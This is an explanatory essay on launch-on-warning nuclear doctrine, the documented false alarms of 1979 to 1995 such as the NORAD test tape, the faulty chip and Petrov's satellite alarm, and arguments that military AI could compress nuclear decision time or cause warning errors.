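# Launch on warning and the debate over AI-accelerated warfare

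## Launch on warning, launch under attack and the minutes they leave

Launch on warning means launching a nuclear counterstrike because sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The idea dates from the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building missiles that could travel from one country to the other in about half an hour. Launching early keeps an enemy from destroying the missiles on the ground, but a leader has to decide within minutes, relying on warning systems that have given false alarms. Analysts of military artificial intelligence often treat launch on warning as the nearest precedent for their worry about AI, that war will move too fast for people to catch a mistake.

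### The silo problem and four answers to it

A missile in an underground silo is always ready to launch but cannot move. Once a rival knows where the silos are and has warheads accurate enough to hit them, it can plan a counterforce attack, which targets weapons and command systems rather than cities. The main protection against this is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. When both sides have it, neither gains much by going first. Strategists use the term strategic stability for the resulting situation, in which neither side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Vulnerable silos undermine that stability by putting pressure on both sides, since their owner may want to fire the missiles before losing them and the rival knows this.

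The worry grew in Washington around 1970, when officials feared that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the US arms control delegation, saw three options, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group. The United States could build a first-strike force of its own, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move the deterrent to sea. Nitze thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but thought the United States might end up with it anyway.

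A state that keeps its silos can give its leader the most time to decide by riding out an attack, which means absorbing the first strike and retaliating with the forces that survive. The leader then has hours or days. This works only if enough weapons survive and someone with authority is still alive and able to reach them. For the United States, the surviving weapons would mostly be on submarines at sea, though some analysts expect AI-aided tracking to make the submarines' survival less certain.

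Launch under attack falls between launch on warning, the hastiest response, and retaliating after absorbing the attack. Under the stricter usage, leaders launch under attack once they judge the attack confirmed, while missiles are still arriving. During the Cold War, however, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch on warning and launch under attack identically, as a launch between detection and the first impact. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became the best-known critic of these postures, told the National Security Archive that commanders with pre-delegated authority had to wait for confirmation, and that Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" for this delayed reaction. American writers now often use the phrase for any launch before impact, so how much evidence they think the president would have varies by author.

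The remaining answer is to arrange retaliation in advance by delegating authority to officers or machines. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in the mid-1980s and which Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. If the leadership had switched the system on during a crisis, sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the General Staff was lost, authority to fire passed to a crew in a deep bunker. That crew could launch command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, insisted that people in the bunker made the final decision, while others have described a system that could launch the missiles on its own.

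Perimeter required actual explosions, so it was not launch on warning. Yarynich argued that it discouraged hasty launches, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow regardless has less reason to fire on a doubtful radar warning. Some people in the United States have since proposed automated retaliation too.

### Where the thirty minutes go

Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly that a missile launched from land takes 30 minutes to reach its target, and one launched from a submarine as little as 15. A country that launches on warning has to detect the attack, decide to respond and launch its own missiles within that time.

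Detection takes the first few minutes. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket exhaust, and a processing station turns the signal into an alert. US defence officials estimate that China's satellites take 90 seconds to detect a launch and that an alert reaches a command centre in three to four minutes, according to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). An operator then has to judge whether the signal is real. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional scenario, built from open sources, in which an American crew does this in under two minutes.

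If the warning holds up, officers convene a conference and bring in the president, who hears an assessment and a set of options. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president alone decides, and gives the order through the "football", a suitcase of communications equipment that a military aide keeps close by. Military officials authenticate the order and send it to the crews.

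Launching the missiles also takes time, and estimates of how much vary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington security organisation, puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. Falcone and colleagues report that US planners allowed at least five minutes for an effective counterstrike. In a Cold War study, the contractor McDonnell Douglas estimated fifteen minutes, eleven of them for the launch crews alone. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, thought that crews needed three at most.

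With the five-minute figure, an attack from land leaves 25 minutes for detection, assessment, briefing and decision. Blair put the time for the decision itself at no more than 10 minutes, as The Japan Times (2017) reported, and the NTI brief gives at most 12. The rest is spent establishing that an attack is under way and getting the right people on the line.

For an attack from submarines, the same subtraction leaves 10 minutes for everything. If detection and assessment take about five of those, the president has perhaps five, assuming an instant connection. In 1981 Pentagon analysts looked at a worse case, in which submarine missiles targeted the command system itself, the attack that most threatens the president. They found that the first missiles would hit command posts and communications 3.5 minutes after the first one broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure they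 examined could get a warning assessed, a decision made and an order out in that time.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, points out that the flight time of the incoming missiles limits how long a president has to decide. Even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes.

### Why officers wait for a second kind of sensor

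US procedure calls for an attack to be confirmed by "dual phenomenology", which means two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally an infrared satellite and a ground radar. The two are prone to different false signals. For example, solar glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared camera, but it produces no radar echo. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. The manual lists solar glare as background noise, along with the aurora and known satellites.

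A rough calculation shows how much this helps. In 1969 a White House analyst expected the new warning satellites to produce about one false alarm a year. If a radar network did the same, each false alarm lasted ten minutes, and the two systems' errors were independent, their false alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. The McDonnell Douglas analysts had this sort of reasoning in mind when they called the chance of a correlated false alarm "infinitesimal".

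The check's weak point is that it assumes the two feeds are independent. Both run through computers and people, and an error there can make a false attack look real whatever the sensors report. A misloaded test scenario did this in 1979, and a faulty chip did it in 1980. A hacker who could insert false data into both feeds would also defeat the check. The 2011 manual acknowledges that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

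According to the manual, commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional war chose what they call "assured" warning, which means they want reports as fast as possible and accept that more will be false. A false report there sends soldiers to shelter. For an attack on the United States, where a false report could start a nuclear war, the manual gives priority to unambiguous warning.

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning takes time. A satellite detects a missile almost at once, but a radar can't detect it until it climbs above the radar's horizon. In the Archive's documents, satellites give nearly 30 minutes' warning of an attack from land, and the radars of the early 1960s gave 15. Waiting for the radar could therefore take up to about 15 minutes, half the flight. The launch takes another five, which leaves 10, the same as Blair's figure. The match is partly luck, because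 the radar number is old, but the calculation shows how the time is used. A president could regain most of that time by acting on the satellite warning alone, but would then lack the best protection against a mistake.

### The argument over keeping the option

The United States wrote a launch-under-attack option into its nuclear war plan in 1979, over objections from inside the White House. William Odom, a military officer on the national security staff, argued that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also asked what the counterstrike would hit, since many of its targets were Soviet silos that would by then be empty. A Pentagon review the year before had accepted that a president could decide in the time available, but objected to any policy that would force a president to do so.

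Defenders start from deterrence. Chambers and colleagues argue that a Russian planner who hoped to destroy American missiles on the ground could never be sure of finding them there, and would face a president with minutes to think and hundreds of weapons available. They consider the danger of a mistake real but very small, because officers identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision on nuclear use. They add that even a president who believed a false report would seldom have good reason to answer with a massive strike, since submarines would survive to retaliate later.

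Critics call the practice of keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes "hair-trigger alert". Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, warned that the US launch protocol could push a president into retaliating in haste. The president faces a "use or lose" decision because silo missiles that aren't launched may be destroyed within a quarter of an hour. George W. Bush, as a candidate, said that high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture in office.

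One remedy is de-alerting, which means physically changing the missiles so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare. Chambers and colleagues argue that in a crisis both sides would rush to put their missiles back on alert, and the faster side would have a reason to attack before the slower one finished. The race itself would bring nuclear weapons into the confrontation earlier than necessary. They add that crews who no longer train for daily alert would be out of practice when a crisis came. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy had rejected de-alerting for the first of these reasons.

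The reply has much less force against a different proposal, "decide under attack", because it leaves the missiles ready. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once led the North American warning command, set out the proposal for the Carnegie Endowment (2019). He warned that time pressure could end in disaster if a president failed to answer a real attack or answered a false one. He therefore argued that the president should be able to order a delayed response. As Falcone and colleagues describe it, the president would respond to a warning by ordering some or all of the forces to strike later. If the attack is real, the forces carry out the order even if the president has died or lost contact. If no warheads land, the president cancels it.

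The logic resembles Yarynich's defence of Perimeter, and the hazard is similar too, because an order that carries itself out needs a reliable way to stop it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack on several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications to block any cancellation. They answer that after a false warning the other channels would still be intact, with time to use them. That is plausible, but it depends on a command system that even defenders of the present posture describe as ageing and exposed to cyberattack.

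Both critics and supporters of launch on warning cite the submarines. If enough of them would survive any first strike, the United States can retaliate without launching on warning, so the option adds only a little deterrence. But a president would then also have little reason to use it on doubtful evidence, which makes it less dangerous. The remaining question is whether prompt launch is more likely to deter a deliberate Russian disarming strike or to make a mistaken American launch possible. Both probabilities are small, and nobody has good numbers for either. The critics have one advantage, because there have been many false alarms and never a disarming strike.

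### American, Russian and Chinese postures now

The United States keeps the option to launch under attack but says it does not rely on it. Chambers and colleagues describe this as the policy of several administrations, and the Pentagon repeated it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. US forces and plans are meant to withstand a first strike, so that a president who waits can still retaliate. Only the president can order nuclear use. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the head of Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising the command system, while humans would keep the final say over nuclear weapons.

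Russia probably relies on the option more heavily, because land-based missiles make up more of its force. The National Security Archive read Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 as pointing strongly to a posture of counterstrike on warning. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the country among the conditions for nuclear use. This permits launch on warning but does not make it automatic. Korda wrote in January 2026 that Russia, like the United States, checks a warning with two kinds of sensor before authorising retaliation. Historians still disagree about the Soviet period. Blair held that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture.

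China's posture is changing. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. China has also built three large fields of missile silos, which give it the same problem that troubled Nitze. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, describes progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, similar to launch on warning, in which ground radars would probably corroborate satellite detections. It also reports that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024.

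Beijing has not confirmed any of this. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 mentions improvements in early warning and "rapid response" but does not endorse launching before impact (Liang, 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson restated the policy of no first use and of keeping forces at the minimum level that security requires (China Military Online, 2026, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*). Launching on warning can be consistent with no first use if the enemy has already fired, but launching on a false warning would break the pledge.

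## Nuclear false alarms and misread signals, 1979 to 1995

Three false alarms, two American (1979 and 1980) and one Soviet (1983), are documented well enough to follow almost minute by minute. Each time, computers falsely indicated an attack, and officers recognised the mistake before anyone ordered a nuclear response. A NATO exercise in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 are related cases, but these were real events, and the doubt is about how Moscow interpreted them.

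American officers dealt with warnings through three levels of conference call. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at unusual data. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would have added the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, found that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

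### The test scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live warning display. Because it simulated a mass raid, the staff at first saw nothing wrong with it and began the procedures for a real attack. The system automatically sent the same warning to command centres elsewhere in the United States, in Canada and in Britain.

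Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded under the heading *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within a minute they noticed that this data did not match the display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured to when NORAD itself expressed confidence that there was no attack.

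*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012) reports that NORAD launched ten fighters and that the president's flying command post took off without him. Retellings such as *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) also say that nuclear bombers prepared to launch, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went on alert.

Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. According to Burr, test software running on NORAD's new computers had crossed into the live display, and engineers could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test site. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, put the cost at $16 million.

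Brown found the episode reassuring overall because people had quickly overridden a computer's mistake. But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, privately complained of "complacency" about such alarms.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the screen at SAC headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. Secretary of Defense Brown told President Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980) that in less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC did this even though it doubted the data, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based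 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had realized within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the conference call did not end until 32 minutes after the false data first appeared, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because convening the threat assessment conference had started its takeoff procedure. It stayed in the air for several hours.

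A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, in the device that assembled these messages, began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it got its data by another route. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

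Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June they reproduced it. A software patch installed after the first alarm failed to stop the second. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again during the 17-minute alert. NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in later tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that finding in Brown's July report.

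Secretary of Defense Brown was less comfortable this time. He wrote that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", although he still trusted the people who ran it. He also worried that after enough false alarms somebody would ignore a real warning.

The best-known story about these alarms may date from June 1980 rather than November 1979. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Burr dates this to November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. But the time of the call fits June better, and the National Security Archive quotes Odom as saying that he monitored the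 June conference call and found it "eerie".

### Petrov and the satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in the bunker south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) a red screen with the word "launch" on it and a reliability rating of "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

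The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. But the satellite's images, which people monitored separately, did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the BBC that the protocol gave priority to the computer. He still telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. He decided in under five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

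Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up almost exactly. High clouds over the field could then have reflected enough infrared light to look like rocket exhaust. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but near the equinox that angle let it in. The cloud cover is a guess, but it fits the official inquiry, which reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult light. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

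Podvig has corrected the popular version, repeated by the BBC, in which Petrov saved the world by not passing the alarm on. The computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and it appears to have reached the General Staff. Petrov added his judgement that it was false. He had no authority to launch anything, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning. There is no sign that the General Staff considered acting on it, and no account describes Soviet missile forces going on alert.

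Podvig also argued, for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), that the worst realistic outcome was a "preliminary command", which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would not have been given until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This argument depends on his view that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, which Blair disputed. If Blair was right, Petrov's decision mattered more, but Podvig praises it either way because Petrov could not have known what his superiors would do.

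### Able Archer 83 and the Norwegian rocket

About six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In 1990, a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) calls this the strongest evidence that the danger was real. Soviet forces reacted to the exercise. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* describes photographs of fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany when normal flights had been suspended for a week. The National Security Archive (2013) found that the exercise had at least four features that earlier ones lacked, which weakens the claim that it was too routine to alarm anyone.

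The CIA played down the danger in 1984. The historian Simon Miles, who has worked in former Warsaw Pact archives, argues that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise and understood what it was. There is good evidence that Soviet forces took precautions, such as arming fighters, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders thought war was imminent. Commanders could have taken these precautions without expecting an attack, just as SAC started its bombers' engines in 1980 on data it already doubted.

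On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway towards the North Pole. A Russian early-warning radar detected it and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much bigger than any previously fired from that site. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal through which Russian leaders would authorise a strike.

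Podvig doubts that Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase during the alarm. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and some evidence suggests that aides showed Yeltsin how his worked the day after. According to Podvig, even if Yeltsin did open it during the alarm, he and his commanders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and nobody reports that they did.

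### How far to believe an alarm

When attacks are very rare, even a good sensor's alarms can nearly all be false. Suppose a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 990, and about a million false alarms. Only about 0.1% of alarms would therefore mean an attack.

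In a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100. Over 10,000 such days, the same sensor would catch 99 of 100 attacks and give about ten false alarms, so an alarm would mean an attack about 91% of the time. Any alarm from this sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990, so the odds after an alarm depend on the odds before it.

An alarm from a second, independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again. On the quiet day, that raises the probability from 0.1% to about 50%, which is why it helps to check a satellite against a radar. But if one false alarm in ten came from a component that both sensors relied on, the second alarm would raise the probability to only about 1%.

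Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the 1979 warning did not look like a local glitch because it appeared at more than one command post. But the main displays at those posts all received their data from the same NORAD computer, so their agreement did not confirm the warning. Only the direct feeds from the satellites and radars were independent. In 1980 the screens showed conflicting information, which made the error easier to spot.

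Real first-stage warnings were far weaker evidence of an attack than the one in the example. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, roughly one every four days. If each conference counts as an alarm, a detection raised the odds of an attack only about fourfold. Almost all the evidence for telling an attack from a false alarm had to come from the checks that followed.

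Petrov reasoned similarly, without the numbers. He thought a surprise attack unlikely and knew that the new satellites were unreliable. Sweeney recounts that he also told The Washington Post that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". If only one real attack in 100 would open with so few missiles, and false alarms usually look small, the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about ten instead of 990. Even on the crisis day, the probability of an attack would then be about 9%.

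In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. His reasoning was good, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion in 1979, when the false warning showed an attack as large as a real one. It could also lead an officer to dismiss a real but small first strike aimed at the command system.

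### The limits of the record

People have concluded from these cases both that humans catch the errors machines make and that the system is safer than it looks because its safeguards worked. Hart and Goldwater made both points about June 1980, writing that "the total system worked properly" because the human part of it had judged the data correctly. The effects of human judgment and technical safeguards can't be separated in these cases, because the American officers needed both to catch the errors. Engineers had given them direct sensor feeds, and someone had to compare those feeds with the main display.

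Three successes are also a small sample. If every serious alarm had a one-in-five chance of ending in a launch, three in a row would still pass without a launch about half the time. The 147 conferences are a larger sample, but most of them tested only the first layer of checking.

The known cases are also not a fair sample. NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, although its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary and drawn mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In January 1978, in a close parallel to the NORAD test scenario, a Soviet radar commander showing the equipment to a party official ran a simulated Chinese attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In another incident,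 in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and one obeyed. Dramatic cases are more likely to become known, so the record may exaggerate the danger. It may also understate the danger, because if an alarm had led to nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to study it.

No one knows what would have happened in worse circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Burr summarises, argues that officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if tensions had been higher. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and American commanders held a threat assessment conference because of one missile's track.

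Podvig thinks the poor reputation of the Soviet equipment helped, because operators expected it to be wrong. Conventional air defence crews, by contrast, have sometimes trusted their equipment when it was wrong. A more reliable warning system would give fewer false alarms, but its operators would find each one harder to dismiss.

### *WarGames* and Petrov Day

The Air Force Historical Foundation credits the 1979 alarm with inspiring *WarGames* (1983), a film in which a teenager breaks into a NORAD computer and starts a simulation that officers take for a Soviet attack. Ronald Reagan watched it that June and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a break-in could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan was told that the problem was much worse than he thought. In 1984 he signed a directive on protecting government computers. Petrov became known only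 after the Soviet collapse. Rationalists, a community centred on the website LessWrong that includes many AI safety researchers, now mark 26 September as Petrov Day. In 2019 the site's administrators began giving trusted users codes that could take down its home page, to see whether anyone would use them. No one did that year, but in 2020 someone posing as the administrators sent a message that tricked one user into entering the code, and the page went down.

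## The argument that AI will shorten decision time

People who warn that AI will leave leaders less time to decide about nuclear weapons usually point to one of three mechanisms. AI-directed forces may fight faster than leaders can follow (tempo). AI may find the missiles and submarines a country needs for retaliation, so its leaders feel they have to launch early (vulnerability). Or AI in warning systems may make mistakes that the people on duty miss because they trust it too much (error). *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), touches on all three. According to SIPRI's summary, AI outside nuclear weapon systems may compress decision timelines, opaque advice from software may bias a leader towards acting, and autonomous weapons may threaten second-strike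 forces.

Faster tempo, vulnerability and error affect decision time differently. The half hour of warning before a ballistic missile arrives stays the same, because AI does not make the missile fly faster. A faster tempo would shorten the hours or days of crisis before anyone launches. Vulnerability could push a country to switch from riding out an attack to launching on warning, which would leave it minutes to decide instead of hours or days. Error makes the available minutes more dangerous without reducing them.

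### Hyperwar and flash war

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, popularised the word "hyperwar" in 2017. They meant fighting in which machines do almost all the observing, deciding and acting, while people set the aims beforehand. A force that gets through those steps in seconds can act again before a slower opponent has responded to its last move. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon until 2024, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this speed is much of the attraction for armed forces.

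Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, modelled his warning about a "flash war" on a stock market crash. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and the index recovered most of the loss within half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. Scharre worries that opposing weapons could set each other off in the same way, with nobody able to pause the fighting or cancel the results.

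The comparison works best for weapons already within reach of each other, such as drones over a front line or software inside an opponent's network. Trades are only data, but ships and troops take hours or days to move, which gives people time to notice that something has gone wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) describes a slower spiral. Undersea sensors near the Russian naval base at Murmansk pick up an unknown object. Russia puts naval and air forces on high alert, the United States detects this and does the same, and the object turns out to be a drone that an American ally has lost control of. People could still give every order in this scenario, even though a machine causes the confusion.

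A faster conventional war affects nuclear decisions only if it threatens a country's nuclear forces or its ability to use them, so the weapons' targets matter more than their speed. Horowitz suggests that a government might adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance if it fears losing a war, or its own leaders, before it has time to think. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war that is going badly and fast. He acknowledges that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communication links.

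### What AI would have to find

The best-known early study of AI and nuclear risk, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), is mainly about vulnerability. It reports on three workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held in May and June 2017. At the first, 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, worked through future crises, such as one in which Russia had gained a large lead in nuclear arms. The second brought 19 people to San Francisco, including prominent AI researchers. At the third, near Washington, 15 people, mostly nuclear and AI policy specialists, discussed what to do about the problems raised at the first two. The workshops collected informed opinion but did not test it, and Geist and Lohn thought that the AI engineers who came were more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

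RAND's 2018 paper "How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?" sorted expert opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the important tasks, such as telling a missile launcher from a decoy, would be too hard for AI even in 2040. "Alarmists" thought that even AI that barely worked would frighten rivals, and some Alarmists wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an opponent could fool AI. A country that knows how to hide its launchers from an AI tracker has less reason to fire them early, but an attacker that thinks it can fool an AI warning system may be more willing to strike.

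The disagreement was sharpest over mobile missiles, which Russia and China drive around on large trucks so that an enemy can't target them in advance. Even if AI gave an attacker a truck's exact position at the moment of firing, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be almost 7 kilometres away when a missile with a ten-minute flight arrived, somewhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. With a two-minute flight, the area would be 25 times smaller. Similarly, in RAND's more detailed model, covering one launcher took three of the most powerful American submarine warheads after a ten-minute flight, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by. The threat therefore depends on where the attacker's weapons are as well as how good its AI is, and Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep such weapons at a distance.

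An attacker would also have to destroy nearly every launcher. If it had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, about five would survive on average, and it would have a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. Five surviving missiles could destroy several cities, so a sensible attacker would hold back. But the other side would know it could lose 95% of its force, and might not want to rely on its enemy's restraint. This is why Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising if rivals merely believe it works, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works.

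Geist and Lohn's main real-world example is the Sarmat, a large Russian missile with several warheads that sits in a silo. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn infer that Russian leaders came to doubt that the mobile missiles would survive, and decided to ensure retaliation by launching during an attack. If they are right, the Sarmat is an example of the vulnerability mechanism. But Russia also wanted to replace ageing Soviet missiles and get past American missile defences, and it kept deploying mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn also mention a planned system to protect the Sarmat's silos from incoming warheads, which would make more sense if Russia hoped that some of the missiles could survive an attack. And Russia feared American surveillance and precision weapons in general, with AI as only one part of that threat.

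Submarines are harder to find. Boulanin and colleagues report that naval specialists view with "extreme scepticism" the idea that drones could make the oceans transparent, because seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. Drones could more plausibly watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach the open sea. That would worry countries with only a few missile submarines, such as China, France, India and Britain. Horowitz adds that even watching these passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with the AI.

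Boulanin and colleagues list several ways a government might respond to fear of AI. It might rush its own AI into service, build more nuclear weapons, drop a promise of no first use, put its missiles on higher alert or automate retaliation. They conclude that higher alert would leave leaders less time in a crisis. However, participants in their workshops doubted that fear of AI would lead a government to raise its alert level unless relations were already getting much worse. China's recent progress towards launching on warning is consistent with a response to AI, but its new silos would be vulnerable to accurate missiles with or without AI.

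### A new Petrov incident

SIPRI's work on these questions began with workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo in 2018 and 2019, and the institute published a volume of essays for each region. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) collected the views of 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. They worried more about armed forces overlooking the limits of ordinary machines than about superintelligent ones. Software that has learned from examples can fail badly when a situation differs slightly from those examples, and its makers often can't explain why. Several contributors thought that AI mostly made old nuclear risks worse, so remedies such as lower alert levels would still help.

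The project's final report retells the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 as cases in which people caught a machine's mistake. Boulanin and colleagues then describe a modern version imagined by workshop participants, in which a warning system that uses machine learning wrongly reports an attack. Some thought officers would trust such a system more because it usually performed better, and would stop checking it. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that nuclear states therefore never rely on a single system. Others answered that a poorer or more frightened state might skip the checks. Another worry was that officers who mostly watch software do the work would lose track of the situation and be unable to tell a malfunction from a cyberattack or a real warning.

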